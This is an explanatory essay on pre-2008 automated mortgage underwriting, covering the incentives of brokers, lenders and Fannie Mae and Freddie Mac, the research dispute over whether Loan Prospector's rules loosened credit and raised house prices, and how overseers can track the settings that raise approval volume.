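# Automated mortgage underwriting before the 2008 crisis, and how to oversee models that drift toward approval volume

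## How automated underwriting worked and who earned money from approvals

Automated underwriting software judges whether a mortgage application is an acceptable risk and returns a recommendation, usually to approve it or to refer it to a person. US lenders adopted it in the mid-1990s. *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the credit and bankruptcy blog Credit Slips, reports that about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through such a system by 2002. The core of the system is a scorecard, a statistical model that estimates default risk from the application. Whoever runs the system also picks a cutoff, the level of estimated risk above which it no longer approves automatically. The configuration is everything set around the scorecard: the cutoff, eligibility rules, the inputs used or ignored, exceptions, and what happens after each recommendation.

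The most widely used systems were Desktop Underwriter from Fannie Mae and Loan Prospector from Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee US mortgages. Their stated purpose was to sort loans by risk, but lenders and brokers earned their income from approval volume, the number or value of loans they got approved in a period. Changes to settings, data or pay can make a system favor volume while its stated purpose stays the same. This objective drift is hard to spot without knowing how the system's parts fit together and who profits from approvals.

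### One application, from broker to investor

Suppose that in 1995 a buyer with gross pay of $3,400 a month wants a $100,000 house and has $10,000 to put down. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the home's value, is 90 per cent. This ratio matters because a borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless the debt exceeds the sale price. The debt-to-income ratio is monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income. At 8 per cent over 30 years, this loan costs about $660 a month. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, put property tax and home insurance in the mid-1990s at roughly 1.75 per cent of a home's value a year, which adds $146 a month. With a $250 car payment, the total is $1,056, or 31 per cent of the buyer's income.

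A credit score is a single number that summarises a person's record of borrowing and repaying. The best known is the FICO score, which Fair Isaac introduced in its modern form in 1989. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, recount that many mortgage lenders doubted such scores would help them, because the house secures the loan. In Freddie Mac's modelling, however, borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to reach foreclosure as those above 660. Suppose this buyer scores 640 and will have $2,000 in savings left after the purchase, enough for two to three months of housing costs.

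Each of these figures needs evidence. A lender can check income against payslips, tax returns and bank statements, or accept less proof. In *Underwriting*, Zhao quotes a former mortgage banker who recalled that lenders began to drop some documents as they automated, because they collected only what the software required. Alt-A loans, as they were known by the 2000s, often combined fair credit scores with thin proof of income. Subprime loans went to borrowers with weak credit, though the boundary was disputed and later mattered in court.

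Our buyer goes to a broker, who collects the papers and sends the application to a lender. The lender funds the loan and soon sells it. The purchaser may be Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, or an investment bank that pools the loan with others and sells claims on the payments to investors. This pooling and selling, called securitisation, moves the risk away from the lender. *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004), a research paper from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator, describes how this chain replaced the older kind of lender that made a loan, kept it and collected the payments. In 2002 brokers originated more than 65 per cent of single-family loans, and 62 per cent of new mortgages ended up in securities.

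| Party | What it earned | What it lost if the borrower defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | A fee when the loan closed | Usually nothing |
| Lender that sold the loan | Fees from the borrower and a profit on the sale | Usually nothing, unless the loan's buyer could make it take the loan back |
| Servicer, which collected the payments | A small yearly share of the balance | The fee, and the cost of chasing late payments |
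| Mortgage insurer, on many loans above 80 per cent of value | A premium | The part of the loss that its policy covered |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | A guarantee fee, or the interest on loans it kept | The rest of the loss |
| Bank that arranged a private securitisation | Fees and a trading profit | Little, apart from loans or securities it still held |
| Investor in a private securitisation | Interest | The loss, with the riskiest claims hit first |

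A lender that sold a loan could still lose money on it, mainly if it had to buy the loan back. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could demand a repurchase when a loan had broken their guidelines, and private buyers often demanded one when the borrower missed payments almost at once. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2007) reproduced one lender's figures, in which early missed payments accounted for 80 per cent of repurchase requests. The loss from a default in the third year was much more likely to fall on the guarantor or the investors.

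An approval from Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software was also worth money in itself. Feldman (1996) noted in *Mortgage Automation Threat*, written for the Minneapolis Fed, that both companies waived certain financial commitments they normally required of lenders when their own systems had underwritten the loan. Fannie Mae also offered volume discounts and rebates. Freddie Mac collected roughly $400 for each Loan Prospector approval in late 1995, according to a trade report that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite. Top executives at the lending companies profited through the share price. The New York Times calculated that Angelo Mozilo, the head of the lender Countrywide, had made $406 million from selling its stock since 1984.

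Freddie Mac set the cutoff Loan Prospector used to accept loans, and it bore the losses when accepted loans it had bought defaulted. In a private securitisation, lenders and loan buyers set the rules, but investors who had no part in setting them bore much of the loss.

### Rules, imitation and statistics

Before 1990 a person would have read our buyer's file and applied knockout rules, which set a maximum for each ratio. The usual limits were 28 per cent of income for housing costs and 36 per cent for all debts. This buyer, at 24 and 31 per cent, is under both. In practice underwriters made exceptions for marginal cases, for example by letting a large down payment make up for a high debt-to-income ratio. They learned to do this from older colleagues, but Foote and colleagues point out that mortgage defaults are so rare that no single underwriter saw enough of them to learn the real trade-offs.

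The first large attempt at automation copied human underwriters. In 1991 Countrywide began work on an expert system, a program that encodes the reasoning of specialists as rules. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*, a 1995 paper by the developers Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, gives the aims as more output per branch, more consistent decisions and lower cost. The system, CLUES, went into use in February 1993 and by 1995 handled more than 8,500 loans a month across over 300 branches. If CLUES approved a loan, Countrywide funded it without further review. All other loans went to a human underwriter. The design did not test whether the underwriters it copied had been right. One industry professional later wrote that by 1995 people in the business seriously questioned the accuracy of such systems.

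Fannie Mae's early Desktop Underwriter had the same limitation. It came out at about the same time as Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan show that it mostly automated the manual guidelines Fannie Mae already published. Fannie Mae didn't move it to rules much like Freddie Mac's until around 1997.

Freddie Mac had started from loan records. Its analysts took large numbers of past mortgages, marked each as defaulted or not, and estimated how much each characteristic added to the chance of default. Those estimates become weights, and the weights can become points. One early product was a single-page form, the Gold Measure Worksheet, which Freddie Mac wrote to help underwriters assess loans in a programme for lower-income buyers. The underwriter added up risk units, and 15 or fewer met the standard. Foote and colleagues score three hypothetical loans on it. One of them has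 the same profile as our buyer:

A fixed-rate loan with a 90 per cent loan-to-value ratio totals 17 units if the borrower has a credit score of 640, a debt-to-income ratio below 32.6 per cent and two to three months' savings. The credit score adds 17 units and the other factors add zero.

So the buyer who passed the ratio limits fails the worksheet by two units. Another of the three loans has a debt-to-income ratio above 50.5 per cent, which no ordinary manual limit would allow. The ratio adds 30 units, but a credit score over 790 subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14.

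Freddie Mac compared its worksheet with human underwriters after buying about 1,000 loans from a major lender and coming to doubt their quality. Scoring a sample of 700 on the worksheet took a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method passed about half, though not the same half. Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed, while the loans the underwriters rejected performed about as well as those they approved. The difference is probably real, but Freddie Mac was testing its own tool on loans from one programme, all of which a lender had already approved by hand. The result supports the worksheet's ranking of borrowers in the mid-1990s but provides little evidence about how many of them a lender could safely approve.

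Loan Prospector put this approach into software. Freddie Mac piloted it in 1994 and released it on 14 February 1995. Freddie Mac (2002) describes it as the first statistically based automated underwriting service for home loans. That is fair for systems on general sale, although the mortgage insurer PMI had been building its own statistical system since the 1980s. A lender or broker typed in the credit, income and property details and got an answer within minutes. For most loans the answer was either "accept", which meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without more analysis, or "caution", which sent it to a human underwriter.

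### Four places where the outcome can change

An approval system therefore has four parts: the inputs, the scorecard, the cutoffs and rules, and what people do after the recommendation. The worksheet makes it easy to change one part while keeping the others fixed. In the table below, the six-unit credit for savings comes from Foote and colleagues' examples, but the new weight and the new limit are invented.

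| What changes | Risk units | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 15 | Refer to a person, who declines |
| Inputs: the broker enters five months of savings, which takes off 6 units | 11 | 15 | Approve |
| Scorecard: analysts cut the charge for a score of 640 from 17 units to 14 | 14 | 15 | Approve |
| Cutoffs and rules: managers raise the limit to 18 | 17 | 18 | Approve |
| People: the reviewer grants an exception | 17 | 15 | Refer, then approve |

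The buyer has the same job, savings and chance of default in every row. In three of the four approvals, the scorecard's formula has not changed, so a reviewer who examined only the formula would find nothing wrong.

In practice, smaller lenders often used Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter for loans that neither system was built to handle, because those were the systems they had. A mortgage insider writing on Calculated Risk (2007) explains that the investors who bought such loans then imposed an "overlay", a set of rules the loan had to meet on top of the software's approval. For a single loan, a broker might enter the data, Freddie Mac might supply the scorecard and an investment bank might set the overlay.

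Lenders had commercial as well as procedural reasons to stand by an automated approval. Richard Bitner, who ran a subprime lender, wrote in HousingWire that the approval gave a broker a firm answer to give the borrower and the estate agent. A lender that later declined the loan upset the broker and made its own system look unreliable, when lenders were competing hard for brokers' business.

### What supporters promised

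There were serious arguments for automated underwriting. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), written by three people who worked at Freddie Mac, reports that during the refinancing boom of 1992–93 borrowers struggled to reach a lender by phone and approved loans took two months on average to close. Studies of racial discrimination in lending had also raised doubts about leaving decisions to individual judgement. When Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for written assurance that the software would be good for borrowers, Freddie Mac replied in 1996 that statistical models would be more accurate than people, less subjective and cheaper to run.

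The most attractive promise of automated underwriting was access to credit. Freddie Mac's economists often cited Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, a self-employed woman earning $19,000 a year who wanted to buy a $105,500 house. The payments would take nearly 45 per cent of her income, and many lenders would have refused her. Automated underwriting approved her in three days. For borrowers who went on to repay, a rigid limit on payments relative to income would have been a mistake, though how far such approvals loosened credit overall is a separate question.

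The evidence that automated underwriting saved money and time is more mixed than its promotion suggested. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reported a Fannie Mae study that put the saving at about $1,300 a loan for retail lenders. But one early user told a trade journal in 1996 that Loan Prospector did not appear to save anything after fees, though it might in volatile periods. Although the software returned a decision in minutes, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that adoption shortened the wait between application and closing by only about four days for home purchases. Foote and colleagues find that processing times fell sharply between 1995 and 1998, but only for refinancing. They suggest that buyers and sellers choose their closing dates for reasons other than processing speed.

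Faster answers also let the same staff process more loans. In *AU, Borrowing Costs and the Profitability of Mortgage Origination*, Feldman (1996) listed higher loan volume and sales of other products to customers among the ways lenders might profit from automation. He treated the higher volume as an ordinary commercial benefit, as almost anyone would have at the time.

### From launch to collapse

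- 1995–1997: Nine lending and brokerage companies start with Loan Prospector, which evaluates 38,248 loans in its first year. Growth is slow at first. In the first half of 1997 less than a quarter of eligible loans pass through either company's system.
- 1998: Another refinancing boom leaves lenders short of underwriters, and use jumps. Loan Prospector evaluates 2.07 million loans, four times the previous year's figure.
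- 1999: Freddie Mac opens Loan Prospector to brokers over the internet, so the person whose fee depends on the approval can now run the application.
- 2001: Loan Prospector evaluates 7.38 million loans, in the same year that Freddie Mac adjusts it to accept more of them. The combined share of the two companies' systems levels off at just over 60 per cent.
- 2002: Subprime lending, which grew from $40 billion in 1994 to about $160 billion in 1999, still relies largely on people. Subprime lenders tell Temkin, Johnson and Levy (2002), in *Subprime Markets, the Role of GSEs, and Risk-Based Pricing*, that they do not penalise underwriters for departing from written guidelines.
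- 2004: Most subprime lenders now have some form of automated underwriting, by Bitner's account. Having a system did not mean using it for every loan: The Real Deal's *Subprime’s own HAL 9000* (2007) gives automated underwriting's share of subprime loans as at most 40 per cent three years later.
- 2005: Banks compete harder for the loans of New Century, a large subprime lender. Many feel they have to loosen their standards to get them, according to traders in a Washington Post report that Calculated Risk's *New Century Update* (2007) quotes.
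- 2007: New Century, by then the second-largest subprime lender, is close to bankruptcy in March, as Associated Press' *Subprime lender on brink of bankruptcy* (2007) reports, and files for it in April. Its chief executive had called subprime lending "an excellent business for the long term" four months before the March report.
- 2008: In September the US government takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose guarantees have left them with losses they cannot absorb.

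## How much of the loosening came from the software

Between the mid-1990s and the peak of the boom, US lenders came to accept much larger mortgage payments relative to income. Anyone who oversees an approval model needs to know whether the software caused a change like this or only carried it out, because the remedies differ. A better scorecard would have helped much less if the loosening came from managers, politicians or overconfident buyers than if it came from the scorecard and its rules.

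Researchers disagree about how much of the loosening came from the software. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, at Rice University and the Dallas Fed, find that Loan Prospector's new rules let people borrow more and pushed up house prices. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, at the Boston and Cleveland Feds, agree that the rules changed, but think they were sound and had little effect on prices. Peter Wallison and Edward Pinto of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, blame government pressure to lend to poorer households.

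### Same automation, different rules

A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the loosening came from the software, because interest rates and house prices also moved in the mid-1990s, and lenders that automate early may be more ambitious than the rest. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan instead use a natural experiment, comparing early users of Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter. Both systems had their first users in 1994, but Loan Prospector applied new rules while Desktop Underwriter still applied the old manual ones. Any effect of automation itself, such as faster answers, should therefore appear in both groups.

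Economists call this method difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose loans that are large relative to the borrower's income make up 15 per cent of lending in both groups in 1993. By 1996 they make up 20 per cent at Loan Prospector lenders and 17 per cent at Desktop Underwriter lenders. The 17 per cent is the estimate of what the Loan Prospector share would have been without the new rules. The estimated effect of the rules is therefore three percentage points, which makes the share of large loans about 18 per cent higher than expected (3 divided by 17).

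The method fails if the lenders that chose Loan Prospector were already planning to lend more freely. This is a real concern because the comparison involves only 27 lenders, nine of them on Loan Prospector. But most seem to have picked the system of whichever company they already sold loans to. Fleet Mortgage, for example, told a trade journal that it started with Desktop Underwriter because about 60 per cent of its business went to Fannie Mae. The results barely change when Johnson and Tzur-Ilan replace each lender's actual choice of system with the one predicted from its 1992 loan sales.

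The public lending records of the 1990s do not include debt-to-income ratios, so the study counts loans above 2.5 times the borrower's annual income. The buyer from the previous section, who earns $40,800 and borrows $90,000, has a loan of 2.2 times income. If this buyer borrowed $102,000, or 2.5 times income, with the same 10 per cent down payment and car loan, debt payments would take 34 per cent of income. The threshold is therefore a rough substitute for the old 36 per cent limit.

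In the latest version of the study, revised in spring 2026, adopting Loan Prospector raised the share of these loans by about two percentage points, or roughly 10 per cent, from an average of 22 per cent. The average loan grew by about 5 per cent of the borrower's income, or about $2,000 for our buyer.

Earlier drafts gave larger estimates. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) put the increase at around 30 per cent. Its January 2025 version (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) gave 18 per cent, and *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) gave 17 per cent. The latest version makes a tighter comparison by dropping refinancing, stopping in 1996 and comparing only loans that went to the same type of purchaser. The direction of the effect is the same in every version, but the widely quoted 18 per cent is out of date,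 since the latest version cuts it by almost half.

The most convincing check uses loans that the new rules should not have affected. Government-insured loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae had to meet other requirements, whatever Loan Prospector recommended. If lenders using Loan Prospector had simply become more aggressive, these loans should also have grown relative to income. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find an effect close to zero for these loans.

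Reports from the time also describe a change in the rules. A 1996 Washington Post article described Loan Prospector approving loans with debt-to-income ratios as high as 72 per cent. At first these approvals went mainly to borrowers with an offsetting strength, such as a large down payment or an excellent credit record. By 1999 both companies were buying loans with high ratios in a much wider range of cases.

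The new rules also seem to have been good for business. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that by 1996 the early Loan Prospector lenders had increased their number of loans by 117 per cent more than the early Desktop Underwriter lenders had. Some of that growth probably came from taking customers from competitors, and the estimate does not adjust for location. Still, lenders who saw the growth would have had a commercial reason to follow.

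### From local prices to a national estimate

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measure the effect on house prices by comparing ZIP codes where the early Loan Prospector lenders had a large market share in 1993 with ZIP codes where they had a small one. An extra 4.4 percentage points of market share (one standard deviation) raised prices by about 1.8 per cent by 1996. Prices in the two groups of ZIP codes had moved together before 1994. The study finds no significant price effect in places with a strong presence of similar lenders that had the same ties to Freddie Mac but did not adopt the software early.

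Automation alone had no significant effect on prices in a comparison of early Desktop Underwriter lenders with similar lenders that had not yet automated. This result is weaker than the main finding, because lenders that volunteer for new software may differ from those that wait, and an insignificant estimate does not prove that the effect was zero. But it fits the rest of the evidence. For an overseer, the date a firm's rules change therefore deserves more attention than the date it installs a system.

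The national figures are much less certain than the local ones, and they have changed a good deal between drafts:

| Version | Increase in loans above 2.5 times income | Local price effect of one standard deviation of exposure | National estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 18 per cent | 1.5 per cent by 1997 | Prices up 24 per cent from 1993 to 2002, about three quarters of real growth |
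| December 2025 | 17 per cent | 1.8 per cent by 1996, 3.9 per cent by 2000 | About half of price growth from 1993 to 2005 in the ZIP codes studied |
| Spring 2026 | About 10 per cent | 1.8 per cent by 1996 | Prices up 16 per cent from 1993 to 2005 |

In the January 2025 version alone, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan say in one place that the systems explain "more than half" of national price growth and in another that they explain around three quarters. Both figures come from the same calculation. Real house prices rose by about 32 per cent between 1993 and 2002. If a lender's adoption pushes prices up for only two years, the systems account for a 14 per cent rise, or 44 per cent of the total. If the push lasts four years or more, they account for 71 to 77 per cent. "More than half" is a loose summary of that range, and the lowest estimate is below half. Changing the year in which Desktop Underwriter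 is assumed to have switched to similar rules makes little difference.

The shorter horizon is probably safer. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan say their estimates are more credible close to 1994, and suggest that much of the later growth came from feedback, as buyers saw prices rise, expected further increases and bid higher. In the December 2025 version, counting only the price response up to 1995 cuts the systems' share of national growth from about half to about 20 per cent. The new rules may still have caused the rest indirectly, through buyers' expectations.

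All of these national estimates also extrapolate far beyond the local evidence. The study measures the effect of differences in exposure of a few percentage points, while national use of the two systems rose from zero to about 60 per cent of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, nearly 14 times the 4.4-point difference. Scaling up the local effect in proportion would give a price rise of about 25 per cent. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate 16 per cent, partly because they allow for places where builders can add houses more easily, which holds prices down.

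The calculation also assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first ones, and that there was enough money to fund larger loans everywhere. With a fixed supply of funds, more borrowing would have raised interest rates and offset some of the effect. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the supply of mortgage funding did expand in these years. The local result is good evidence that the rules raised prices, but the 16 per cent is better treated as a rough indication that the national effect could have been large.

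### The case that the models were right

Foote, Loewenstein and Willen begin by asking why people default. A job loss alone seldom leads to default, because the borrower can usually sell the house. A borrower whose house has lost value but who still has an income will usually keep paying. Default typically requires both at once, which economists call a double trigger.

On this view, a lender learns fairly little from the debt-to-income ratio at the time of the application. Our buyer's debts take 31 per cent of income. Suppose a more cautious buyer's debts take 20 per cent. If pay halves, the ratios become 62 and 40 per cent, and both households are in trouble. If pay stops, neither can meet the payments from income. A large down payment or ample savings offers better protection, because a large down payment makes it easier to sell and savings can cover the payments for a while.

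The data available in the 1990s supported lenders' decisions to relax the limit. Foote and colleagues cite a 1970 study of 13,000 loans in which the ratio had little effect on default, and a 1996 Federal Reserve study that found the link weak at best after accounting for other factors. However, the models had been trained on loans made under the stricter rules.

Foote and colleagues then ask which borrowers gained. They estimate, for each year, how strongly the size of a new mortgage rises with the borrower's income:

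log(loan) = α + β × log(income)

A high β means that richer households borrow much more than poorer ones. For illustration, a household with twice the income takes out a loan about 52 per cent larger if β is 0.6, but only 32 per cent larger if β is 0.4. If lenders relax an income limit, the households it held back can borrow more while the others borrow as before, so β should fall. If everyone becomes optimistic about house prices, loans should grow at all income levels and β should stay about the same.

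In two datasets, β fell during the 1990s and stopped falling in the 2000s. Foote and colleagues conclude that technology loosened income limits in the 1990s, but that the boom of the 2000s was caused by a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Young people with at least some college education gained most from the earlier change. The old limits had made them wait to buy because their current incomes were low compared with what they could expect to earn.

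Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) make the fullest argument about prices in an earlier version, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*. They reasoned that if looser income limits had driven up prices, prices would have risen faster in poorer neighbourhoods, where newly approved buyers would be shopping. In the late 1990s, prices in low-income ZIP codes rose no faster than in richer parts of the same cities. They did rise faster after 2002, but also after 2012, when credit was tight, so a faster rise in cheap areas is not by itself a sign of loose lending. Foote and colleagues also find that during the 1990s more homes moved from renting to owner-occupation than the reverse, contrary to the usual pattern. That extra supply could have absorbed much of the new demand.

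They do suggest that the software may have contributed to the later boom by making it easier to borrow and lend, which helped people act on mistaken hopes about prices. The trouble may have been a housing-finance system "that worked too well". In its summary of the 2019 version of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, the Boston Fed is firmer, saying that defaults rose because borrowers and lenders both expected prices to keep climbing, and that the new technology had not corrupted lending.

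### Where the two studies collide

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan answer the argument about poorer neighbourhoods with their finding that Loan Prospector increased borrowing at all income levels, with no larger effect among low-income borrowers. If so, a comparison of poor and rich ZIP codes would miss most of the price effect, because prices would rise in both. They also object that Foote and colleagues treat the technology as if lenders had adopted it as soon as it came out. Use took off only in 1998, which better matches the rise in national prices.

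Foote and colleagues wrote before these estimates appeared, but their results raise two difficulties for the estimates. First, if the new rules helped borrowers at all income levels about equally, it is not obvious why β, which measures the link between loans and income, fell nationwide in the same decade. Part of the reason may be that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan follow 27 lenders up to 1996, while the national figures also include lenders that relaxed limits by hand for borrowers with good credit scores, as Freddie Mac began to encourage in 1995. Second, rental homes moved into ownership, which should have restrained prices over the longer run that the national estimate covers.

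Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have the stronger evidence on whether the rules raised prices because they compare lenders that got the rules with similar lenders that did not. Foote and colleagues infer the effect from national patterns that many things could have shaped. Neither study settles what drove events in the 2000s.

Both could also be right about the models. A scorecard estimates the risk of one loan and treats the house price as fixed. That is reasonable if one lender relaxes a rule for a few borrowers, but when most lenders relax it, buyers can bid more for the same houses, so the rule itself affects prices.

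If easier credit has raised prices by 16 per cent, as in the latest national estimate, our buyer's $100,000 house would sell for about $86,000 without that increase. If the extra credit disappears and the price falls back soon after the purchase, the buyer will owe more on the $90,000 loan than the house is worth, even though the application showed 10 per cent equity and every figure on it was accurate. Checking the scorecard against individual defaults would not reveal this problem while prices were still rising.

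### The case against government housing goals

Wallison and Pinto blame earlier government housing policy. A 1992 law required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to meet goals for the share of their business that served lower-income households and underserved areas. Regulators raised these goals, the main one from 30 per cent in the early 1990s to 56 per cent in 2008. The Clinton administration's National Homeownership Strategy of 1995 called for eight million more homeowners by 2000, and its 100 proposals included more flexible underwriting. Wallison and Pinto argue that the two companies could meet the goals only by accepting weaker loans, and that the loosening spread because the rest of the industry followed their standards.

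This argument challenges the story of independent technical progress more than it may appear to. Freddie Mac wrote its worksheet for Affordable Gold, a lower-income lending programme. Foote and colleagues report that the programme had already raised the usual limits on housing costs and total debts to 33 and 38 per cent of income. A company that needs to buy more loans made to people with modest incomes has good reason to welcome a model in which income matters less. The model may still be correct, but the company has less incentive to question it.

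However, there are strong objections to treating the goals as the main cause. Several studies compare neighbourhoods just below the income line at which loans counted towards the goals with those just above it. If the goals had changed lending a lot, lending should jump at the line. Foote and colleagues cite three such studies, covering the 1992 law and the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, and none found much of an effect. A defender of Wallison and Pinto could fairly reply that this method misses any loosening that applied on both sides of the line. But Foote and colleagues note that the link between loans and income stayed weak after the boom, when the companies' policy goals had changed.

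The Loan Prospector comparison is another reason for doubt. Both companies were subject to the goals in 1994–96, yet loans that were large relative to income increased faster at lenders using Freddie Mac's system. The goals could have influenced the design of that system, but they can't by themselves explain why lenders using Fannie Mae's system did not show the same increase.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, split over the issue. Wallison, a member, wrote his own dissent, drawing on Pinto's count of about 27 million subprime and other weak loans. The majority's 2011 report concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had contributed to the crisis without being a primary cause, and that the goals had added only marginally to their risky lending. As evidence, it compared loans to borrowers with credit scores below 660. At the end of 2008, 6.2 per cent of those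 that the two companies had bought or guaranteed were seriously delinquent, against 28.3 per cent of those in private securitisations.

That gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two companies led the market into its worst loans. It doesn't clear them completely, since they loosened their standards and lost enough to need a government takeover. Some of the dispute is about which loans count as subprime. Pinto included many loans because of a low credit score or another weak feature, even when they performed far better than loans from specialised subprime lenders.

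### What is missing for 2003–2006

The best evidence, the comparison of early adopters, ends in 1996, before the worst lending. It covers software from two companies whose loans later performed better than those in private securitisations. Private subprime systems in 2003–2006 had different owners, data and investors, and even in 2007 they made only a minority of subprime lending decisions. It would be a mistake to apply the 10 per cent increase from Loan Prospector to them.

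In *Did technology contribute to the housing boom?*, Lewellen and Williams (2021) provide causal evidence about another technology that private lenders used, an electronic registry called MERS that made it cheaper and faster to sell mortgages. Using Massachusetts records, they found that MERS expanded lending, mainly by nonbank lenders to low-income borrowers, and that foreclosure rates were also higher. MERS did not judge applications, so technology could evidently loosen subprime credit without changing how lenders scored applicants. The fact that subprime lenders automated and subprime lending grew therefore does not show that their underwriting software was responsible.

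To separate the effect of automation from the effect of rule changes, a researcher would need to compare subprime lenders that automated at about the same time, only some of which changed their rules. The researcher would also need records of when each rule changed. An overseer of a current system is in a better position because the firm can keep those records from the start.

### Why shared systems make errors move together

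When underwriters at hundreds of lenders used their own judgement, they made many mistakes, but not all the same ones. Some lenders were too strict with self-employed borrowers while others were too lenient, so part of the error cancelled out across the market. Errors in a shared system don't cancel out this way, because they affect every lender that uses it.

The effect can be calculated. Suppose each scorecard's forecast of the default rate for some type of loan is typically off by 2 percentage points. If n lenders of equal size each have their own scorecard, and the correlation between any two scorecards' errors is ρ, the typical error for the market as a whole is:

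2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Arrangement | Typical error for the whole market |
|---|---|
| 100 scorecards with unrelated errors | 0.2 percentage points |
| 100 scorecards with errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.4 percentage points |
| One scorecard used by all 100 lenders | 2.0 percentage points |

The middle row matters because separate models are often less independent than they look. Lenders that fit their scorecards to the same past data tend to miss the same things. Having two suppliers did not guarantee much variety either. By early 1999, the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were buying had very similar debt-to-income ratios, which suggests their systems had come to apply similar rules.

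Johnson and Tzur-Ilan look for this effect in house prices. For pairs of counties, they measure how far different lenders in the two places had adopted the same system, and test whether prices moved more closely together where shared use was greater. After Loan Prospector arrived, a one-standard-deviation increase in shared use raised the correlation between the two counties' price growth by about one percentage point. Shared use of Desktop Underwriter made no difference in 1994–98. An effect appears only when the data extend to 2003, by which time Desktop Underwriter also had new rules. The effect is small, but the timing again suggests that it came from the rules rather than from automation itself.

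The market is still concentrated. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems underwrote around two-thirds of all new US mortgages in 2023. The January 2025 version of the study puts the figure at over 80 per cent, but Johnson and Tzur-Ilan count only loans to people buying a single-family home to live in, and they include loans that went through the scorecard of the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer. On either measure, a rule change by one of these organisations can reach lenders across the country almost at once. Each lender may see only a modest rise in its own approvals, and cannot tell from its own figures that its competitors have loosened by the same amount in the same month. The organisation that runs the shared system can see this, and can also correct a bad rule for all its users at once.

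## Finding the settings that raise approval volume

Fannie Mae's published standards for an ordinary house purchase changed little between 2006 and 2011. In both years the maximum loan-to-value ratio was 95 per cent and the benchmark debt-to-income ratio was 36 per cent. The main difference was a minimum credit score, which Fannie Mae had added by 2011. Someone comparing the two rulebooks would conclude that standards were much the same at the height of the boom as after the crash.

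Most of the change happened outside the published standards. *FHFA's Oversight of Fannie Mae's Single-Family Underwriting Standards* (2012), an audit by the inspector general's office at Fannie Mae's regulator, the FHFA, counts the variances, which are exceptions that Fannie Mae negotiated with individual lenders and wrote into their contracts. Fannie Mae authorised more than 11,000 variances in 2005 and had a little over 600 by September 2011. The count doesn't show how many loans each variance covered, but it does show that the published standards were a poor guide to what Fannie Mae would buy.

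A loan could qualify under the published standards, under a variance, or under Desktop Underwriter's own criteria. An overseer needs a list of settings that covers all three routes.

### How to build the list

The list of settings is easier to build from loans than from manuals. A reviewer can take an application that the system has referred or refused, and ask the people in sales, pricing, credit policy and software what would have to change for the firm to end up with that loan. Each answer is a setting. The reviewer can then record its current value, who can change it, whose agreement that person needs, and which loans would get a different result if it changed.

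Those are the marginal loans, the ones that a change tips from refusal into approval. The most direct way to find them is to run one batch of past applications under the old value and the new one, and keep only the applications whose result differs. For a mortgage system of the 2000s, the list would look something like this:

| Setting | Who could probably change it | What a looser value does to the marginal loan |
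|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | The system's owner | A riskier loan skips human review |
| Special treatment for a group | The owner, often to meet a target | A loan passes while another with the same estimated risk does not |
| Product terms | The owner's product staff | A longer term or smaller down payment makes the same borrower eligible |
| Variance | The owner's account managers and one lender, by contract | That lender's loan passes under a private rule |
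| Lender's own rules | The lender's business staff | The result depends on which lender and which sales channel handled the loan |
| Inputs | Whoever designs the entry screen | The borrower looks safer, or riskier, than the full file would suggest |
| Fee | Pricing staff and negotiators | The firm takes a risk it would have refused at the old price |
| Volume limit | Senior managers | Loans keep coming in after the firm would have stopped buying |

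Product terms can raise approval volume without any change to the debt-to-income limit, but they are easy to overlook because they sound like marketing. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Moves to Placate Lenders* describes plans to change My Community Mortgage, a Fannie Mae range that reached first-time buyers. Borrowers would no longer have to put in at least $500 of their own money, and they could spread the loan over 40 years. For the buyer in the earlier examples, a 40-year term at the same interest rate cuts the monthly payment from $660 to $626 and the debt-to-income ratio from 31 to 30 per cent. Alternatively, the buyer can keep paying $660 and borrow about 5.5 per cent more.

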